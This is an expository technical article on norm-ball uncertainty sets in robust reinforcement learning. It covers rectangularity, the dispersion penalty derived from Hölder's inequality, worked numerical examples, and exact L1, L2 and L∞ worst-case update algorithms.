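# Norm-ball uncertainty sets in robust reinforcement learning

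## What is a norm ball around a nominal model?

Robust reinforcement learning studies decision problems whose dynamics the agent knows only approximately. The agent has an estimate of how the environment responds to its actions, called the nominal model and written $P_0$. Because this estimate is somewhat wrong, the agent considers a set of plausible environments and looks for the behaviour that does best in the worst of them. A simple and common way to define this set is to choose a distance between probability distributions and include every model within a fixed distance of $P_0$. If the distance comes from one of the Lp norms, a family that includes ordinary straight-line distance, the result is a norm-ball uncertainty set.

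### Markov decision processes

The underlying formalism is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it collects a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. For each pair $(s,a)$, they form a row of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the transition model $P$ is the collection of all the rows. The rewards can also be uncertain, but Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls that the somewhat easier case. From here on, the rewards are known and only the rows are uncertain.

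A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with the same probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ at every step. It is deterministic if it puts all its probability on one action in each state. More elaborate policies also depend on the history.

Comparing policies requires a single number, and the usual one is the expected discounted sum of rewards. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward $t$ steps away count $\gamma^t$ times as much as a reward now. The value of a policy in state $s$ is then

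$$v^{\pi}_P(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10.

Nobody computes this by summing over infinite futures. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next, which gives one equation per state. The Bellman operator turns those equations into an update. It takes any vector $v$ of guessed state values and returns a better guess:

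$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, their updates differ by at most $\gamma d$. An operator with this property is a contraction. Applying it repeatedly converges to the same fixed point from any starting guess, and that fixed point is the optimal policy's value. At $\gamma=0.9$, twenty-two updates cut the error by a factor of ten. Taking an action that attains the maximum in each state is optimal, so an ordinary MDP always has a stationary, deterministic optimal policy.

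### Why plan against the worst model?

All of this assumes that $P$ is correct. In practice, $P$ comes from a finite log of observed transitions or a simplified simulator, and the optimiser plans as if it were exact. The errors don't average out, because the optimiser picks the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose two actions are equally good, and each estimated value is independently too high or too low by 1, with equal probability. The larger estimate is then too high three times out of four and exceeds the true value by 0.5 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. The optimiser takes such a maximum in every state of an MDP and uses the result to compute the values of other states.

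As Grand-Clément notes, the value of a policy depends on the transition probabilities through the inverse of a matrix, and a policy that performs well under the estimated model need not perform well under models close to it. Wiesemann illustrates the size of the effect in *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes* with the cart-pole task, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. With a fine model of 50,625 states, the planned policy lasted 32.67 seconds per run. With estimation errors in the model, it lasted 4.68 seconds, while a policy planned robustly under the same errors lasted 15.76. Coarsening the grid to 10,000 states reduced the time even more, to 2.45 seconds, and robust planning again recovered about half of the original performance. These results come from one toy task and are weak evidence of how large the gain would be elsewhere.

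The robust version of the planning problem replaces the single model by an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition models (many papers write "ambiguity set"), and asks for

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

One can read this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an imagined adversary then picks the model in $\mathcal{P}$ that hurts that policy most. The policy's value under that model is its robust value, the lowest it can get from any model in $\mathcal{P}$. So if the data-driven set contains the true model with probability 95%, the chosen policy's value under the true model is at least its robust value with probability at least 95%.

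### Why most uncertainty sets are hopeless

Without restrictions on $\mathcal{P}$, finding the worst model is NP-hard even for a fixed policy. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of search problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, credit the result to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

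Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from the classic NP-hard problem of deciding whether a directed graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a tour that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. Each of the $n$ vertices becomes a state with only one action, so there is no policy to choose. The reward is 1 in the start state and 0 everywhere else. The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains every transition matrix that uses only edges of the graph and whose columns, like its rows, sum to one.

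The adversary tries to keep the walk away from the start state for as long as possible, but the column condition limits the average return time to at most $n$ steps. The value therefore cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it equals this bound only if the walk returns after exactly $n$ steps every time, which requires the graph to have a Hamiltonian cycle. Computing the worst-case value would therefore determine whether such a cycle exists.

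The columns link each state's successors to those of all the other states, so the adversary cannot choose transition probabilities for each state separately, and the Bellman operator can no longer work state by state.

### Rectangular sets

The remedy is to forbid such ties. Write $\Delta(\mathcal{S})$ for the set of all probability distributions over the states. An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if it is a product with one factor per state-action pair,

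$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{sa},\qquad \mathcal{P}_{sa}\subseteq\Delta(\mathcal{S}),$$

and s-rectangular if it is a product with one factor per state,

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s},\qquad \mathcal{P}_{s}\subseteq\Delta(\mathcal{S})^{\mathcal{A}},$$

where an element of $\mathcal{P}_s$ is a full set of rows for state $s$, one for each action.

Under sa-rectangularity, the adversary picks the worst row for each action separately. Under s-rectangularity, it still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can constrain each other. Suppose a state has two actions, and each leads to one of two successors with an unknown probability $\xi$. If each action has its own $\xi$, the set is sa-rectangular. If both actions share the same $\xi$, choosing it to make one action worse also fixes the other action's transition probabilities,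 so the set is only s-rectangular. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. Ho and colleagues argue that s-rectangular sets, which weaken the adversary, are less conservative and typically give better policies, for instance when the set comes from data.

With either kind of product the Bellman machinery comes back. Grand-Clément shows why: for a fixed policy, the adversary now faces an MDP of its own, on the same states, in which an "action" in state $s$ is a choice from $\mathcal{P}_s$ and the rewards have the opposite sign. The robust Bellman operator for the agent is

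$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{\pi_s}\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\;\sum_a \pi_s(a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,v(s')\Big],$$

and it is a contraction with the same factor $\gamma$ as before. In fact contraction comes cheaply. Grand-Clément proves it for any compact uncertainty set, rectangular or not. What rectangularity adds is that the fixed point means something: it is the optimal robust value. For a set with ties between states the same updates still converge, but to the value of a game against a stronger adversary who may ignore the ties.

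For s-rectangular sets, the guarantee that stationary policies suffice also requires convexity, which means that any mixture of two admissible models is admissible. In a non-convex example of Grand-Clément's, one action leads from a start state to a good state with reward 1 and the other leads to a bad state with reward 0, after which the agent returns to the start. The agent does not know which action is which, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the two possibilities. The best stationary policy tosses a coin on every visit to the start, for an expected discounted return of 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, observe which state follows, and choose the correct action from then on, which raises the return to 4.29. If the mixtures are added, $\mathcal{P}$ includes a model in which both actions lead to either state with equal probability. The agent then has nothing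 to learn, and the advantage of memory disappears. Norm balls are convex, so stationary policies suffice for them.

Whether the optimal policy can also be deterministic depends on the kind of rectangularity. In the sa-rectangular case the operator simplifies to

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big],$$

a maximum over finitely many numbers, and some single action attains it. In the s-rectangular case the optimal policy may have to randomise, because spreading probability over several actions can blunt an adversary whose choices for those actions depend on each other. Grand-Clément has a two-state example with $\gamma=1/2$ in which the only optimal policy takes the first of two actions with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, about 0.73.

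These ideas took about forty years to settle. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) posed the max-min problem as a game and gave versions of policy iteration for it. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (White and Eldeib, 1994) described each row by a finite list of linear inequalities, and *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) put upper and lower bounds on every probability. The modern theory dates from two papers published in 2005. Iyengar (2005) attached a set of distributions to each state-action pair and identified rectangularity as the property that makes dynamic programming work. *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) began with the sensitivity of optimal solutions to badly estimated probabilities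 and arrived at the same kind of model. Several groups then extended the results to s-rectangular sets. One of them, Wiesemann and colleagues, also showed how to build the set as a confidence region from an observed history.

### The ball

Rectangularity fixes how the pieces of $\mathcal{P}$ fit together but leaves the shape of each piece open. A norm ball supplies the shape. For $p\ge 1$, the Lp norm of a vector $x$ is

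$$\|x\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The $p$-norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries for $p=1$, its Euclidean length for $p=2$, and its largest absolute entry in the limit $p=\infty$. The total variation distance between two distributions is half their L1 distance, and it equals the amount of probability one has to move to turn the first into the second.

Each $p$ has a dual exponent $q$, defined by $1/p+1/q=1$, so 1 pairs with $\infty$ and 2 pairs with itself. Hölder's inequality states that $|\sum_i u_i v_i|\le\|u\|_p\|v\|_q$. If the adversary changes a row of transition probabilities by a deviation $u$ with $\|u\|_p\le\beta$, and $v$ is the vector of next-state values, then the expected value of the next state changes by at most $\beta\|v\|_q$. The q-norm therefore measures how much the values expose the agent to the adversary's change, and this bound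 is the source of the closed-form penalty on value.

In the sa-rectangular version every state-action pair has its own ball, with radius $\beta_{sa}$:

$$\mathcal{P}_{sa}=\Big\{P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)+u\;:\;\sum_{s'}u(s')=0,\;\;\|u\|_p\le\beta_{sa},\;\;P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)+u\ge 0\Big\}.$$

The s-rectangular version stacks the deviations of all actions in a state into one vector $u_s$ and bounds its norm by a single radius, $\|u_s\|_p\le\beta_s$, with the other two conditions unchanged for each action. For finite $p$, a larger deviation for one action leaves less room for deviations in the others. For $p=\infty$, the largest entry of the stacked vector is at most $\beta_s$ exactly when the largest entry for each action is, so the s-rectangular L∞ ball is also sa-rectangular, with radius $\beta_s$ for every action.

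The two side conditions change the answer. Each row of $P_0$ sums to one, and so must the row the adversary replaces it with, so the deviations must sum to zero. Without this condition, the adversary could choose "models" whose probabilities add up to more or less than one. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, point out that earlier work by Derman and coauthors left the condition out, and they call the resulting setting unrealistic.

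Papers differ in how they keep the probabilities in the ball non-negative. Kumar and colleagues assume a radius small enough that every point in the ball is a valid distribution. Ho and colleagues instead exclude any point with a negative probability. The two conventions give the same set when the radius $\beta$ is small, but different sets once $\beta$ is large compared with the smallest nominal probabilities.

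With three successor states, the possible rows fill an equilateral triangle. Each corner assigns probability 1 to one successor, and the nominal row is a point inside the triangle. In the three-dimensional space of deviations, the L1 ball is an octahedron, the L2 ball a solid sphere and the L∞ ball a cube. Deviations must sum to zero, so they lie on a plane through the centre of the ball, tilted equally towards the three axes. The part of the L2 ball on this plane is a disc.

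The plane of the triangle cuts both the octahedron and the cube in regular hexagons, which have sides parallel to the triangle's and differ only in size. When three numbers sum to zero, the largest absolute value equals the sum of the other two, so the L1 norm is always twice the L∞ norm. Within the plane, an L1 ball of radius $\beta$ is therefore the L∞ ball of radius $\beta/2$. At equal $\beta$, the L1 hexagon lies inside the L2 disc, and the disc lies inside the L∞ hexagon. If the nominal point is near an edge of the triangle, part of the ball extends past the edge, where at least one probability is negative.

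The familiar picture of a diamond, a circle and a square is thus misleading for transition probabilities. With three successors, the L1 and L∞ balls have the same shape. With four, the L1 ball has twelve corners, and at each one the adversary has moved $\beta/2$ of probability from one successor to another. The L∞ ball has six corners, and at each one the adversary has taken $\beta$ from each of two successors and given $\beta$ to each of the other two. The L∞ ball is the simplest form of the interval model of Givan and colleagues. Zhong and Ye (2026) write it that way in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, keeping each probability within the radius of its nominal value and between 0 and 1.

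A small example makes the norms concrete. Take one state-action pair with four possible successors, whose current values are $v=(10, 8, 4, 0)$, and let the nominal probabilities be $(0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$. The expected value of the next state is

$$0.4\cdot 10+0.3\cdot 8+0.2\cdot 4+0.1\cdot 0=7.2.$$

The reward and the discount factor do not depend on the adversary's choice, so for this row the adversary only has to lower the 7.2. The smallest probability is the fourth entry, 0.1, so an L∞ ball with a radius above 0.1 contains vectors whose fourth entry is negative.

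The adversary could move 0.1 of probability from the best successor to the worst, which gives $(0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2)$ and an expected value of 6.2. Or it could take 0.05 from each of the two better successors and add 0.05 to each of the two worse ones, which gives $(0.35, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15)$ and an expected value of 6.5. Both deviations have an L1 norm of 0.2. Their L2 norms are about 0.14 for the first and 0.10 for the second, and their L∞ norms are 0.10 and 0.05. An adversary limited to an L∞ norm of 0.10 could therefore double the second deviation and lower the expected value to 5.8.

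## How does the ball become a penalty on value?

In the sa-rectangular case, the adversary chooses the row in the ball with the lowest expected next-state value for each state-action pair. A general-purpose optimiser can find this row, but it would have to run again for every pair at every update. Norm balls make that unnecessary, because the solution has a formula. The worst row lowers the expected value by the radius times a number that measures how unequal the state values are.

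### Deriving the penalty

Write a row in the ball as the nominal row plus a deviation $u$. Its expected next-state value splits in two:

$$\sum_{s'}\big(P_0(s'\mid s,a)+u(s')\big)v(s')=\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+\sum_{s'}u(s')\,v(s').$$

The adversary cannot change the first sum. It chooses $u$ to minimise the second, the inner product $\langle u,v\rangle$, subject to $\sum_{s'}u(s')=0$ and $\|u\|_p\le\beta$. Suppose for now that every such $u$ gives a valid distribution, with no negative probabilities.

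Hölder's inequality already provides a bound, $\langle u,v\rangle\ge-\beta\|v\|_q$. But the deviation that would attain it usually fails to sum to zero, so the adversary can't use it. The sum-zero condition leads to a tighter bound. Because the entries of $u$ cancel, subtracting the same number $\omega$ from every state value leaves the inner product unchanged:

$$\langle u,v\rangle=\langle u,\,v-\omega\mathbf 1\rangle\ge-\beta\,\|v-\omega\mathbf 1\|_q ,$$

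where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. This holds for every $\omega$, so the best bound comes from the $\omega$ that makes the norm smallest. That smallest norm is the dispersion of $v$, its distance from the nearest constant vector:

$$\kappa_q(v)=\min_{\omega}\|v-\omega\mathbf 1\|_q .$$

The adversary can therefore lower the expected value by at most $\beta\kappa_q(v)$. It can also achieve this. For $1<p<\infty$, let $\omega$ be the minimiser and take

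$$u^*(s')=-\beta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(v(s')-\omega\big)\left(\frac{|v(s')-\omega|}{\kappa_q(v)}\right)^{q-1}.$$

At the minimiser, the derivative of the norm with respect to $\omega$ is zero. This derivative is proportional to the sum of the entries of $u^*$, so the entries sum to zero. The $p$-norm of $u^*$ is exactly $\beta$ because $(q-1)p=q$, and the inner product of $u^*$ with $v$ is $-\beta\kappa_q(v)$. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) verifies the worst deviation in this way. Kumar and colleagues had found the same minimum in 2022 using Lagrange multipliers. The bound is also exact for $p=1$ and $p=\infty$.

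Write $R_0(s,a)$ for the estimated reward. The robust Bellman operator becomes

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a\Big[R_0(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-\gamma\,\beta_{sa}\,\kappa_q(v)\Big].$$

This is the penalty form, which replaces the minimisation with one extra term in the ordinary update for the nominal model. If the reward is also uncertain and may lie up to $\alpha_{sa}$ away from $R_0(s,a)$, the adversary picks the lowest reward, which adds a further $-\alpha_{sa}$ inside the brackets. This term has no factor $\gamma$ because the agent loses the reward immediately, whereas a worse transition reduces the value it gets one step later.

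### The dispersion for each norm

The dual exponent applies to the state values, so the L1 ball gives $\kappa_\infty$ and the L∞ ball gives $\kappa_1$. Three cases have closed forms.

- For the L1 ball, the best $\omega$ is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, and the dispersion is half the range: $\kappa_\infty(v)=\tfrac12\big(\max_s v(s)-\min_s v(s)\big)$.
- For the L2 ball, the best $\omega$ is the mean $\bar v$, and $\kappa_2(v)=\sqrt{\sum_s (v(s)-\bar v)^2}$.
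- For the L∞ ball, the best $\omega$ is the median, and $\kappa_1(v)$ is the sum of the top half of the values minus the sum of the bottom half. With an odd number of states, the middle value drops out.

Kumar and colleagues call $\kappa_q$ the "q-variance". The name is loose even for $q=2$, where $\kappa_q$ equals the standard deviation times the square root of the number of states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses "generalized standard deviation" instead.

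In the running example, with $v=(10,8,4,0)$ and the nominal row $(0.4,0.3,0.2,0.1)$, a radius of $\beta=0.1$ without discounting gives the following.

| Ball | $\omega$ | $\kappa_q(v)$ | Adversary's deviation | Worst row | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5 | 5 | (−0.05, 0, 0, +0.05) | (0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15) | 0.50 |
| L2 | 5.5 | 7.68 | (−0.059, −0.033, +0.020, +0.072) | (0.341, 0.267, 0.220, 0.172) | 0.77 |
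| L∞ | 6 | 14 | (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1, +0.1) | (0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20) | 1.40 |

With the L1 ball, the adversary only moves probability from the highest-value successor to the lowest-value one, so the values in between don't affect the loss. With the L2 ball, it changes each successor's probability in proportion to how far that successor's value is from the mean. With the L∞ ball, it lowers the probability of every successor whose value is above the median by the full 0.1 and raises the probability of every successor below the median by the same amount. The losses increase down the table because each ball contains the one above it.

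For any other $p$, one has to find $\omega$ numerically, but it is only a single number. It solves

$$\sum_{s}\operatorname{sign}\big(v(s)-\omega\big)\,|v(s)-\omega|^{1/(p-1)}=0 .$$

The left side falls as $\omega$ rises. It is positive when $\omega$ equals the lowest state value and negative when $\omega$ equals the highest, so repeatedly halving the interval between them closes in on the solution. If all the values are equal, the dispersion is zero and no search is needed. Each halving takes one pass over the states, and an error of $\epsilon$ in $\omega$ changes the dispersion by at most $S^{1/q}\epsilon$, where $S$ is the number of states. For $p=3$, the example gives $\omega\approx5.61$, a dispersion of 9.27 and a loss of 0.93, between the L2 and L∞ results.

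### When the whole ball is valid

The formula assumes that every point of the ball is a probability distribution. This requires a small enough radius, and the limit depends on the norm. With four successors, a deviation can lower a single probability by at most $\beta/2$ in the L1 ball, about $0.87\beta$ in the L2 ball and $\beta$ in the L∞ ball. In the example, the radius can therefore be at most 0.1 for L∞, 0.115 for L2 and 0.2 for L1. Beyond these limits, the penalty can exceed the true loss.

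A nominal row that contains a zero fails the condition at every positive radius. Such rows are common. For example, a robot on a grid can only reach neighbouring cells in one step. Kumar and colleagues handle these forbidden transitions by requiring the deviation to be zero wherever the nominal probability is zero. The derivation still works, with the dispersion taken over only the permitted successors.

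This can change the penalty a lot. Suppose the example had a fifth state with value 50, which the action never reaches. Over all five states, the L1 dispersion would be 25 instead of 5, and the loss would be 2.5 instead of 0.5. To cause that loss, the adversary would have to take probability from the fifth state, which has none.

In practice people often apply the penalty without checking the condition. Kumar, Derman and colleagues do so, and admit that their set may then include "absurd models" and make the policy more cautious than necessary. They consider this acceptable in model-free learning, where the agent learns from observed transitions without building an explicit model.

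### What the agent pays for

In the penalty $\gamma\beta_{sa}\kappa_q(v)$, the radius $\beta_{sa}$ describes how uncertain the transition row for a given state-action pair is. Without forbidden transitions, the dispersion $\kappa_q(v)$ is the same for every pair, so an update computes it once and then proceeds as usual with slightly lower rewards. The dispersion also does not depend on the nominal probabilities, so a successor that the agent reaches once in a thousand tries counts as much as one that it reaches every other time.

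The penalty applies at every step, so even a small one accumulates. In an example with two states and one action each, the reward is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the nominal model moves to either state with probability 1/2. At $\gamma=0.9$, the nominal values are 5.5 and 4.5. With an L1 ball of radius 0.2 around each row, the robust values also differ by 1, so the dispersion is 0.5 and the penalty is $0.9\times0.2\times0.5=0.09$ per step. Over the whole discounted future, this adds up to $0.09/(1-0.9)=0.9$, which lowers the values to 4.6 and 3.6. Directly evaluating the worst model, in which both rows are $(0.4,0.6)$, gives the same values.

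For any fixed policy, the loss in robust value is $\gamma\kappa_q(v)$ times the expected discounted sum of the radii the agent encounters under the nominal model, where $v$ is the policy's robust value function. A policy can therefore reduce this loss by staying where the radii are small or by making the states more equal in value.

The nominal probabilities enter the update only through an average, so an agent without a model can estimate that average from samples. If the agent observes a transition to $s'$, $v(s')-\beta_{sa}\kappa_q(v)$ is an unbiased estimate of the worst-case expected value for the current $v$. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) uses this estimator for transfer learning, in which an agent trains in one environment and acts in another. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) relies on the same property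 for problems with a long-run average reward objective.

The same calculation works when an agent plans for the best model in the ball. An agent exploring an unknown environment may do this because it favours actions whose effects are uncertain. The ball is symmetric about the nominal row, so the maximum of the inner product is $+\beta\kappa_q(v)$, and the penalty becomes a bonus of the same size. Kumar and colleagues point out that this calculation replaces the linear programmes in UCRL2, an exploration algorithm that searches an L1 ball for the most favourable model.

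### Why the worst model is a rank-one change

In the formula for $u^*$, the state and action appear only through the radius. Everything else depends on $v$. The adversary therefore shifts every row in the same direction, and only the distance varies. For a fixed policy, the worst transition matrix is

$$P^{\pi}_{\text{worst}}=P^{\pi}_0-b\,k^{\top},\qquad b(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\beta_{sa},\qquad k=-u^*/\beta ,$$

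where $v$ is now the policy's robust value function. Every row of $bk^\top$ is a multiple of the single row $k^\top$, which is what it means for a matrix to have rank one. Wherever the agent is, the adversary steers it away from the same valuable states and towards the same poor ones.

Kumar and colleagues proved this in their 2023 work on policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps along the gradient of its value. They also showed that $k$ is the gradient of the dispersion at the robust values, so the adversary takes the most probability from the states whose values add most to the dispersion.

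The rank-one form also simplifies the matrix inverse behind a policy's value. This inverse, $D=(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$, holds the expected discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state. Write $D_0$ for this matrix under the nominal model, and let $x=D_0b$ and $y^{\top}=k^{\top}D_0$. By the Sherman–Morrison formula, a rank-one change in $P^\pi$ then produces a rank-one change in $D$:

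$$D_{\text{worst}}=D_0-\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma\,y^{\top}b}\;x\,y^{\top}.$$

Once the robust values are known, we can compute the visits under the worst model from the nominal visits without a second matrix inversion. In the two-state example, the correction moves 0.9 discounted visits from the first state to the second, whichever state the agent starts in. Each visit to the first state is worth 1, so the agent loses 0.9, as before.

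The rows share a direction only if they have the same permitted successors and their balls use the same norm. If some transitions are forbidden, the direction can differ from row to row, and the change then generally has a higher rank.

### From the norm of v to its dispersion

In machine learning, regularisation means subtracting a penalty from the objective, usually to discourage extreme solutions. Statisticians had long known that for tasks such as classification, some of these penalties amount to planning for the worst data in a set. The first results linking regularisation to robustness in reinforcement learning were partial. Derman and Mannor could bound their regulariser but had no explicit form for it. Husain and coauthors covered uncertain rewards. Eysenbach and Levine showed that policies trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for acting more randomly, solve a particular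 kind of robust problem.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, went further and gave an explicit regulariser for balls of transition models in any norm. They described a policy's robust value as the largest $v$ that stays at or below its one-step update under every model in the set. They replaced these infinitely many constraints with one per state, which requires that $v$ not exceed the nominal update minus the largest loss that any deviation within the ball can cause. *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) later extended the equivalence to Markov games, in which several agents act at once.

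Derman and colleagues left out the sum-zero condition. Without it, the simple Hölder bound is exact, and the penalty for a single state-action pair is $\gamma\beta\|v\|_q$. Their balls are s-rectangular, so their formula also includes a norm of the policy. Kumar and colleagues added the condition in 2022, which replaced the norm of $v$ in the penalty with its dispersion.

In the running example with an L2 radius of 0.1, the norm of $v$ is 13.4, so the loss is 1.34 if the perturbed probabilities don't have to sum to 1, compared with 0.77 if they do. The gap widens when a constant is added to every state value. At $\gamma=0.9$, raising every reward by 10 adds 100 to all four values. This helps all policies equally and should not make any transition look riskier. With the sum constraint, the dispersion stays at 7.68 and the loss at 0.77. Without it, the loss rises to 21.1 because the norm rises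 to 211. To cause that loss, the adversary cuts each of the four probabilities by about 0.05, so they sum to 0.80 instead of 1.

Derman and colleagues tested their formula on a small grid world, where it gave the same values as a direct robust calculation. This supports the algebra for the ball they chose, but does not test whether that ball is realistic. The extended version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), still uses the norm of $v$.

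Without the sum-zero condition, convergence is also a problem, because a row can sum to as much as $1+\beta S^{1/q}$. If $\gamma$ times this total reaches 1, the updates may no longer contract. Derman and colleagues therefore assume that the radius is below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma S^{1/q})$, which is about 0.001 for an L2 ball with 100 states and $\gamma=0.99$. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2023) does not make this assumption. When every row in the ball is a distribution, the contraction factor is $\gamma$ regardless of the number of states, so the radius only has to be small enough to keep the probabilities non-negative.

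## What if the ball contains impossible probabilities?

The penalty form assumes that the adversary can always make the most damaging shift in the ball. But the adversary can't take 0.05 of probability from a successor that has only 0.02. In that case the formula still counts the full 0.05, as if the successor's probability had dropped to −0.03, and overstates the loss.

The penalty is exact as long as the row the adversary picks has no negative entries, even if other points in the ball do. In the running example, the L1 adversary takes probability only from the best successor, which has probability 0.4. The penalty is therefore exact up to $\beta=0.8$, although the ball contains invalid points above $\beta=0.2$. Requiring only the adversary's row to be valid, rather than the whole ball, raises the limit on $\beta$ from 0.115 to 0.68 for L2 and from 0.1 to 0.3 for L∞.

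Sparse models, in which most nominal probabilities are zero, often have no such slack. With the same values $(10,8,4,0)$ and a nominal row of $(0,0.7,0.2,0.1)$, the expected value is 6.4. At an L1 radius of 0.1, the penalty is 0.5, which corresponds to taking 0.05 from the first successor. That successor's probability is already zero, so the adversary has to take the 0.05 from the second one, and the exact loss is $0.05\times 8=0.4$.

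The penalty form can also make an action look worse because a state it never reaches has improved. If the value of the unreached first successor rises from 10 to 20, the penalty doubles and the worst-case expected value falls from 5.9 to 5.4. The exact worst case stays at 6.0.

The error from allowing negative probabilities always has the same sign. Excluding them from the ball leaves the adversary with fewer options, so the exact loss is never larger than the penalty. Any fixed point of the penalty form is therefore a lower bound on the exact robust value, so the guarantee still holds but is more conservative. Ho and colleagues accordingly describe Kumar and coauthors' policy gradient method, which is built on the penalty, as solving a relaxation of the robust problem.

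### The exact L1 update

Petrik and Subramanian, in *RAAM* (2014), solved the exact L1 problem for models that merge many states into one, where the adversary picks how much weight each original state gets. Their procedure works for any row:

1. Sort the successors by value.
2. Add $\beta/2$ to the probability of the worst successor, or less if that would take it above 1.
3. Take the same amount from the best successor. If it runs out, take the rest from the next best, and so on.

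(Their printed pseudocode overwrites each probability before working out how much it removed, so an implementation has to store that amount first.)

With $\beta=1.0$ in the original example, the adversary can move 0.5 of probability mass. It takes 0.4 from the first successor and 0.1 from the second. The worst row is $(0,0.2,0.2,0.6)$, with an expected value of 2.4, so the exact loss is 4.8. The penalty is 5.0, but a loss that large would require the first probability to be −0.1.

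As the radius grows, the loss rises by 5 per unit until the first successor is empty at $\beta=0.8$. It then rises by 4 per unit until $\beta=1.4$ and by 2 per unit until $\beta=1.8$, when all the probability sits on the worst successor. The loss is then 7.2 and can't grow. The penalty keeps growing and reaches 10 at $\beta=2$, which puts the "worst-case" expected value at −2.8, below the value of every successor.

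Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann trace this curve in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020). Their homotopy method starts at radius zero and follows the adversary's best row as the radius increases. A single update needs only one point on the curve, but the rest is useful when several actions share a radius.

### The exact L∞ update

An L∞ adversary can change every entry by at most $\beta$, so it has to spread the probability over several successors. *Fast Algorithms for L∞-Constrained S-Rectangular Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Petrik and Ho, 2021) works out the structure of the solution. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) writes the update as a transfer between two pointers.

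The algorithm sorts the successors by value and puts one pointer on the worst and the other on the best. It then moves as much probability as possible from the better successor to the worse one. The worse successor can gain at most $\beta$, and its probability can't exceed 1. The better one can lose at most $\beta$, or its whole probability if that is smaller. When a successor reaches its limit, its pointer moves one place inwards, and the transfers continue until the pointers meet.

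With $\beta=0.35$, the first transfer moves 0.35 from the first successor to the fourth, and both reach their limits. The pointers then move to the second and third successors. The second has only 0.3, which all moves to the third. The worst row is $(0.05,0,0.5,0.45)$, with an expected value of 2.5 and a loss of 4.7. The penalty is 4.9 because it subtracts the full 0.35 from the second successor, giving it a probability of −0.05.

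Behzadian and coauthors show that, when all the values differ, all successors except at most one gain $\beta$, lose $\beta$ or end up with zero probability. Here the exception is the third successor, which gains 0.3. They also prove that the worst-case value is a convex, piecewise linear function of the radius, so each equal increase in $\beta$ lowers the value by no more than the last one did. For a row without zeros, the penalty form is the first linear piece of this function, extended to all radii.

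### The L2 ball and the truncated values

For L2, the exact worst row has the form

$$p(s')=\max\Big\{0,\;P_0(s'\mid s,a)-t\,\big(v(s')-\omega\big)\Big\}.$$

The number $t$ controls how far the adversary moves the row from the nominal one, and $\omega$ makes the row sum to one. If no entry reaches zero, $\omega$ is the mean of the values and the formula gives the same row as before. Otherwise, one can search for $t$ by bisection. Each step computes $\omega$ for a trial $t$, measures the L2 distance between the resulting row and the nominal one, and then raises $t$ if the distance is below $\beta$ or lowers it if the distance is above $\beta$. If no $t$ reaches a distance of $\beta$, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst successor.

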